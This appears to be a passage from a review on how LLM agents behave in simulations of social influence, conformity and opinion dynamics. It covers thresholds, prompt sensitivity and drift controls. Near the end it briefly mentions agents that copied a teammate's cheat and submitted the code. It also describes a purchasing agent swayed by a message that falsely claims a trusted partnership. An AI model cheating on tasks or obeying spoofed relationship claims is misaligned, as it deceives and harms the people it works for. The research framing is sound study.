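Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, estimated thresholds for agents run on five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent impersonated a participant in an earlier human study and chose repeatedly among energy policies or messaging apps. The options differed in their features and in the share of peers who supported the policy or friends who used the app. The researchers worked out from these choices how much each feature was worth to the agent.

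In both experiments, all five models had lower average thresholds than people. Human thresholds clustered near both extremes: many people would either adopt an option when hardly anyone else had or not adopt it at all. The agents' thresholds were mostly low. The result also held with four other versions of the prompt.

A low threshold doesn't by itself show that an agent is easily influenced, as the last row of the table illustrates. For most of the models, though, social influence seems to partly explain the low thresholds. In the policy experiment, the share of supporters accounted for 13% of total feature importance for people, 51% for GPT-3.5, and between 24% and 32% for three other models. For GPT-5 mini it was only 12%, so that model's low thresholds may be due more to a preference for the policies. Feng, Hitz and colleagues also suggest that agents may give less weight to costs and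 risks that deter people.

Neither experiment varied closeness. The supporters of a policy were always peers and the users of an app were always friends, so we can't tell from the thresholds whether one close friend would have more influence than several acquaintances.

### The crush and the expected ending

One objection to the Activity Fair is that the model only plays a role. Yi's persona links anime to her crush on Arjun, so a model could predict her choice without simulating any conversations, just as a reader could.

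To test how much Yi's persona determines what she picks, some runs could have Arjun lose interest in anime and start to praise soccer. If Yi still picked anime, the outcome would come from her persona. If she followed him to soccer, her choice would depend on what he did, although she might still be playing a girl who follows her crush.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR, for simulations used to draw conclusions about human societies. The table applies the requirements to the Activity Fair.

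| Principle | What it requires | The Activity Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | Met |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do, not to figures supplied by the researcher | Met |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | Met |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents toward the expected result | Doubtful, since a backstory could include a wish to follow another student |
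| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the experiment is about | Unknown |
| Realism | Researchers check the result against data on people | Not met |

The same paper's audit of 576 studies found that only 14 met all six requirements. Six leading models, shown the studies' instructions, correctly identified the experiment's purpose 65.2% of the time. Studies of conformity and peer influence did especially badly, with only 15.6% passing the test of unawareness. The same models judged that about half of the instructions steered agents toward a result. That figure is less certain, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to flag ordinary personality traits. Only eight of the 576 studies dealt mainly with emotion, relationships or social support.

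A model that can identify an experiment may still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether the flaws mattered, the researchers repeated five published experiments with better designs. One had tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend toward balance. Three friends are balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy, but someone whose two friends are enemies of each other is under pressure to take sides.

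In the original design, the prompt labeled every pair as friends or enemies, and 60.7% of the trios ended up balanced. Some agents mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning. The new design gave the agents more varied profiles, made them infer relationships from conversation, and hid the purpose of the experiment. Only 34.4% of these trios ended up balanced, and an agent whose two friends were enemies typically noticed the conflict but kept both friendships. When the researchers tested the changes separately, conversation alone made almost no difference, varied profiles lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26 percentage points.

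This result is the best evidence for the objection that the agents are role-playing a familiar story. Explicit relationship labels led to the textbook outcome, which mostly disappeared when the scenario was harder to recognize. Labels such as "crush" and "best friend" might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test them.

*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests that researchers could avoid such recognition by using models trained only on old texts. Training data that ended in 1950 would leave out Asch's experiments but still include plenty of love stories. This approach might therefore help with studies of conformity and still leave Yi's choice hard to interpret.

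### The same instructions in other words

If a relationship influences agents, the influence should survive small changes in how the prompt describes the relationship. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning that it might not. They asked LLM agents to imitate simple mathematical models of opinion. In one model, each agent adopts the average opinion of its neighbors. In another, it averages only opinions close enough to its own.

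These models specify exactly what each agent's next opinion should be, so the researchers could measure the error of a simulation and see how it changed when they altered the prompt:

sensitivity = | error with the original prompt − error with the altered prompt |

Minor changes in the prompt's wording, and even extra whitespace, affected the quality of the simulation. The sensitivity measure may understate the problem because it compares the size of the errors, not the opinions themselves. If the correct opinion is 0.5 and two prompts lead to 0.3 and 0.7, the errors are equal, so the measured sensitivity is zero even though the agents' opinions differ.

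That work is two years old, and newer models may not react to a stray space. But they can still react strongly to format. Ye and colleagues found that changing the layout of a persona changed how often GPT-5.2 cooperated. The lower adoption thresholds, however, persisted through several versions of the prompt, so not every result is this fragile.

### Plausible conversations that don't fit together

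An agent can also sound convincing at every step of a study yet contradict itself from one step to the next. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested this with nine open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They first surveyed each agent alone to measure its preference on a topic, such as taxes or Coke versus Pepsi, and its openness to changing its mind. Two agents then discussed the topic, and another LLM rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 5. The researchers checked whether the survey results, which they call a latent profile, predicted this rating.

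The broad patterns resembled human behavior. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 when two agents had the same preference to 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. More open pairs also agreed more. Five of the nine models passed the test for the first pattern, and seven passed the test for the second.

The more detailed tests went much worse, and none of the four had more than one model pass:

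- **Shared dislikes:** Two agents who both strongly liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, but two who both strongly disliked it scored only 2.6.
- **Firm stances:** Instructing agents to take a strong position made even opposed pairs agree slightly more.
- **Controversial topics:** Pairs with identical preferences agreed more or less depending on how controversial the topic was.
- **Closed minds:** Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most.

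The last result is a particular problem for simulations of influence, because an agent that describes itself as stubborn may be among the first to give in. Buyl and colleagues similarly found that models' answers to a trust questionnaire poorly predicted how easily another model could persuade them.

The comparison with people is uncertain because the predictions come from theories about people, and no people went through the same procedure. We don't know, for example, whether a judge would give two people who both dislike taxes a high score for agreement. The judging model may also have mistaken shared criticism of a topic for disagreement. These doubts apply less to the result about firm stances, which comes from comparing the same kind of agents with and without an instruction.

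### Yes, no and the wording of the question

How agents change their answers may also depend more on the model than on who is talking to them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model that it had previously answered "Yes" or "No" to a question and that some of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. They measured how many peers had to disagree for the model to change its answer half the time.

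For Gemini 1.5 Flash, whether a yes or a no was easier to change depended on the type of question. On questions about attitudes toward green energy, it took 63% disagreement to turn a yes into a no, but 93% to turn a no into a yes. A yes was also easier to change on questions about intentions, though the difference was smaller. A no was easier to change on values and opinions, and the two were about equally easy to change on beliefs. GPT-4o mini also showed asymmetries, but it changed its answers at much lower levels of disagreement, around 40% to 50%.

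The researchers compare the attitude result to negativity bias, the human tendency to give more weight to bad news. There may be a simpler explanation in the questions.

| Question about green energy (shortened) | Disagreement needed to turn yes into no | Disagreement needed to turn no into yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do you feel positive because it is morally right? | 65% | 95% |
| Do you feel positive because of its financial benefits? | 55% | 95% |
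| Do you feel positive about its benefits for the nation? | 67% | 72% |
| Do you intend to support it because it is morally right? | 78% | 93% |
| Do you intend to support it for its financial benefits? | 70% | 85% |
| Do you intend to support national policies for it? | 82% | 75% |

The large gaps all occur when the question includes a reason. Without one, the gap nearly disappears for attitudes and reverses for intentions. Someone who likes green energy because it limits climate change should answer no when asked whether money is the reason. A no may therefore be hard to overturn because it is more accurate, rather than because it is negative.

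Such an asymmetry can determine what a whole group decides. The researchers asked networks of 100 agents the question about feelings and financial benefits, with 80 agents starting with one answer and 20 with the other. When the majority started with no, every run ended in consensus. When the majority started with yes, some agents still answered no at the end of every run on three of the ten networks, including the one where every agent was connected to every other.

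### Drifting without a partner

Something similar can happen in debates. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents argued in pairs about whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. Half started by strongly agreeing that it is, and half by strongly disagreeing. An agent that accepted its opponent's argument moved one step toward the opponent's position on a seven-point scale, and one that rejected it moved one step away.

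If agents were equally persuasive toward agreement and disagreement, the average opinion should stay near the middle. Llama 3.2 3B agents shifted toward agreement in most networks. They did so even when 70% started out strongly disagreeing, as long as the two sides met often. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly shifted until the prompt included how opinions were distributed among their neighbors, and then they often moved toward agreement too.

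The model's own leaning is a likely cause, but because the experiment used only one statement, we can't tell whether Llama tends to agree with statements in general or leans toward the view that the ship is the same. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* mentions earlier evidence of such leanings, in which agents told to argue for a view drifted toward the model's own biases.

Researchers can measure such drift directly with a control group that never talks. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, surveyed groups of ten agents about subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. In one condition the agents discussed the issue before each survey, and in the other they only answered the surveys. The table shows the final spread of opinions, measured by their standard deviation on a scale from −1 to 1. Every group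 started at 0.47.

| Model | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The Claude Opus 5 agents nearly agreed after discussion, but they converged just as much without hearing from anyone else, so someone who saw only the discussions would wrongly conclude that they had persuaded one another. Discussion seems to have made the Claude Sonnet 5 agents converge less than they would have without it. Each figure comes from only a few runs, but differences as large as those for GPT-4.1 are unlikely to be noise.

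The result changed when the researchers gave the agents personas firmly committed to one side. Without discussion, every agent kept to its side in all five models tested. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did, while the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents remained in two separate camps.

Many of the Claude Opus 5 agents gave up their assigned position after talking to others. This complicates the role-play objection, because agents that only acted out their personas as committed advocates should have remained committed. The Opus agents could have switched to another familiar story, in which reasonable people meet in the middle, but the discussion still caused the switch, since it didn't happen in the control without discussion. That control also removed the agents' own written statements, so part of the change may come from writing these rather than from reading what others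 wrote.

### Influence that follows a script is still influence

When an agent acts in the world, why it follows a friend may matter less than the fact that it does. If a company's purchasing agent switches suppliers because a message claims to come from a trusted long-term partner, the company pays the new supplier whether the model judged the partner to be reliable or reproduced a cliché about loyalty. In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied a teammate's cheat submitted the code, whatever led them to copy it. Deployed agents also normally have a role in their prompt, so behavior that depends on a role is part of how they work.

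Feng, Hitz and colleagues simulated what happens when people let agents decide for them, in networks based on real friendships among US students. They gave some members the adoption thresholds of people and others those of LLM agents. With GPT-3.5 agents as 20% of the network, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in a network of people only, and a new messaging app gained 2.22 times as many users. When an agent adopts early, its human friends also see one more adopter.

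However, the agents in that study impersonated survey participants, whereas a shopping agent has instructions to serve its user and probably no friends in its prompt. A finding about Yi and Arjun therefore doesn't automatically apply to such an agent. The sensitivity to wording is also a reason to test the exact prompt a company plans to use, including with messages that falsely claim a close relationship.

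A study's claims determine whether it needs a comparison with people. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert state that they make no claims about how humans act. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses "normative influence" only as a label for one of its test settings, without suggesting that a model feels social pressure. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that are only about machine collectives. Without this exemption, its rule on interaction would count against prompts that simply list what others answered, which many of the best-controlled experiments on LLMs use.

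Kaiya and colleagues' conclusion from the Activity Fair is also about agents, so the lack of data on real students doesn't count against it.

A claim about people needs human data, such as the voting records that Bond and colleagues used to study close friends on Facebook. If simulated voters also followed their close friends, the result would add little to that evidence, since a model could have learned the pattern from reports of the Facebook experiment. A better test would start with a question nobody has answered, such as whether students prefer a club praised by a friend who knows little about it or one praised by a stranger who knows a lot. Researchers could publish the agents' answer before asking the students.
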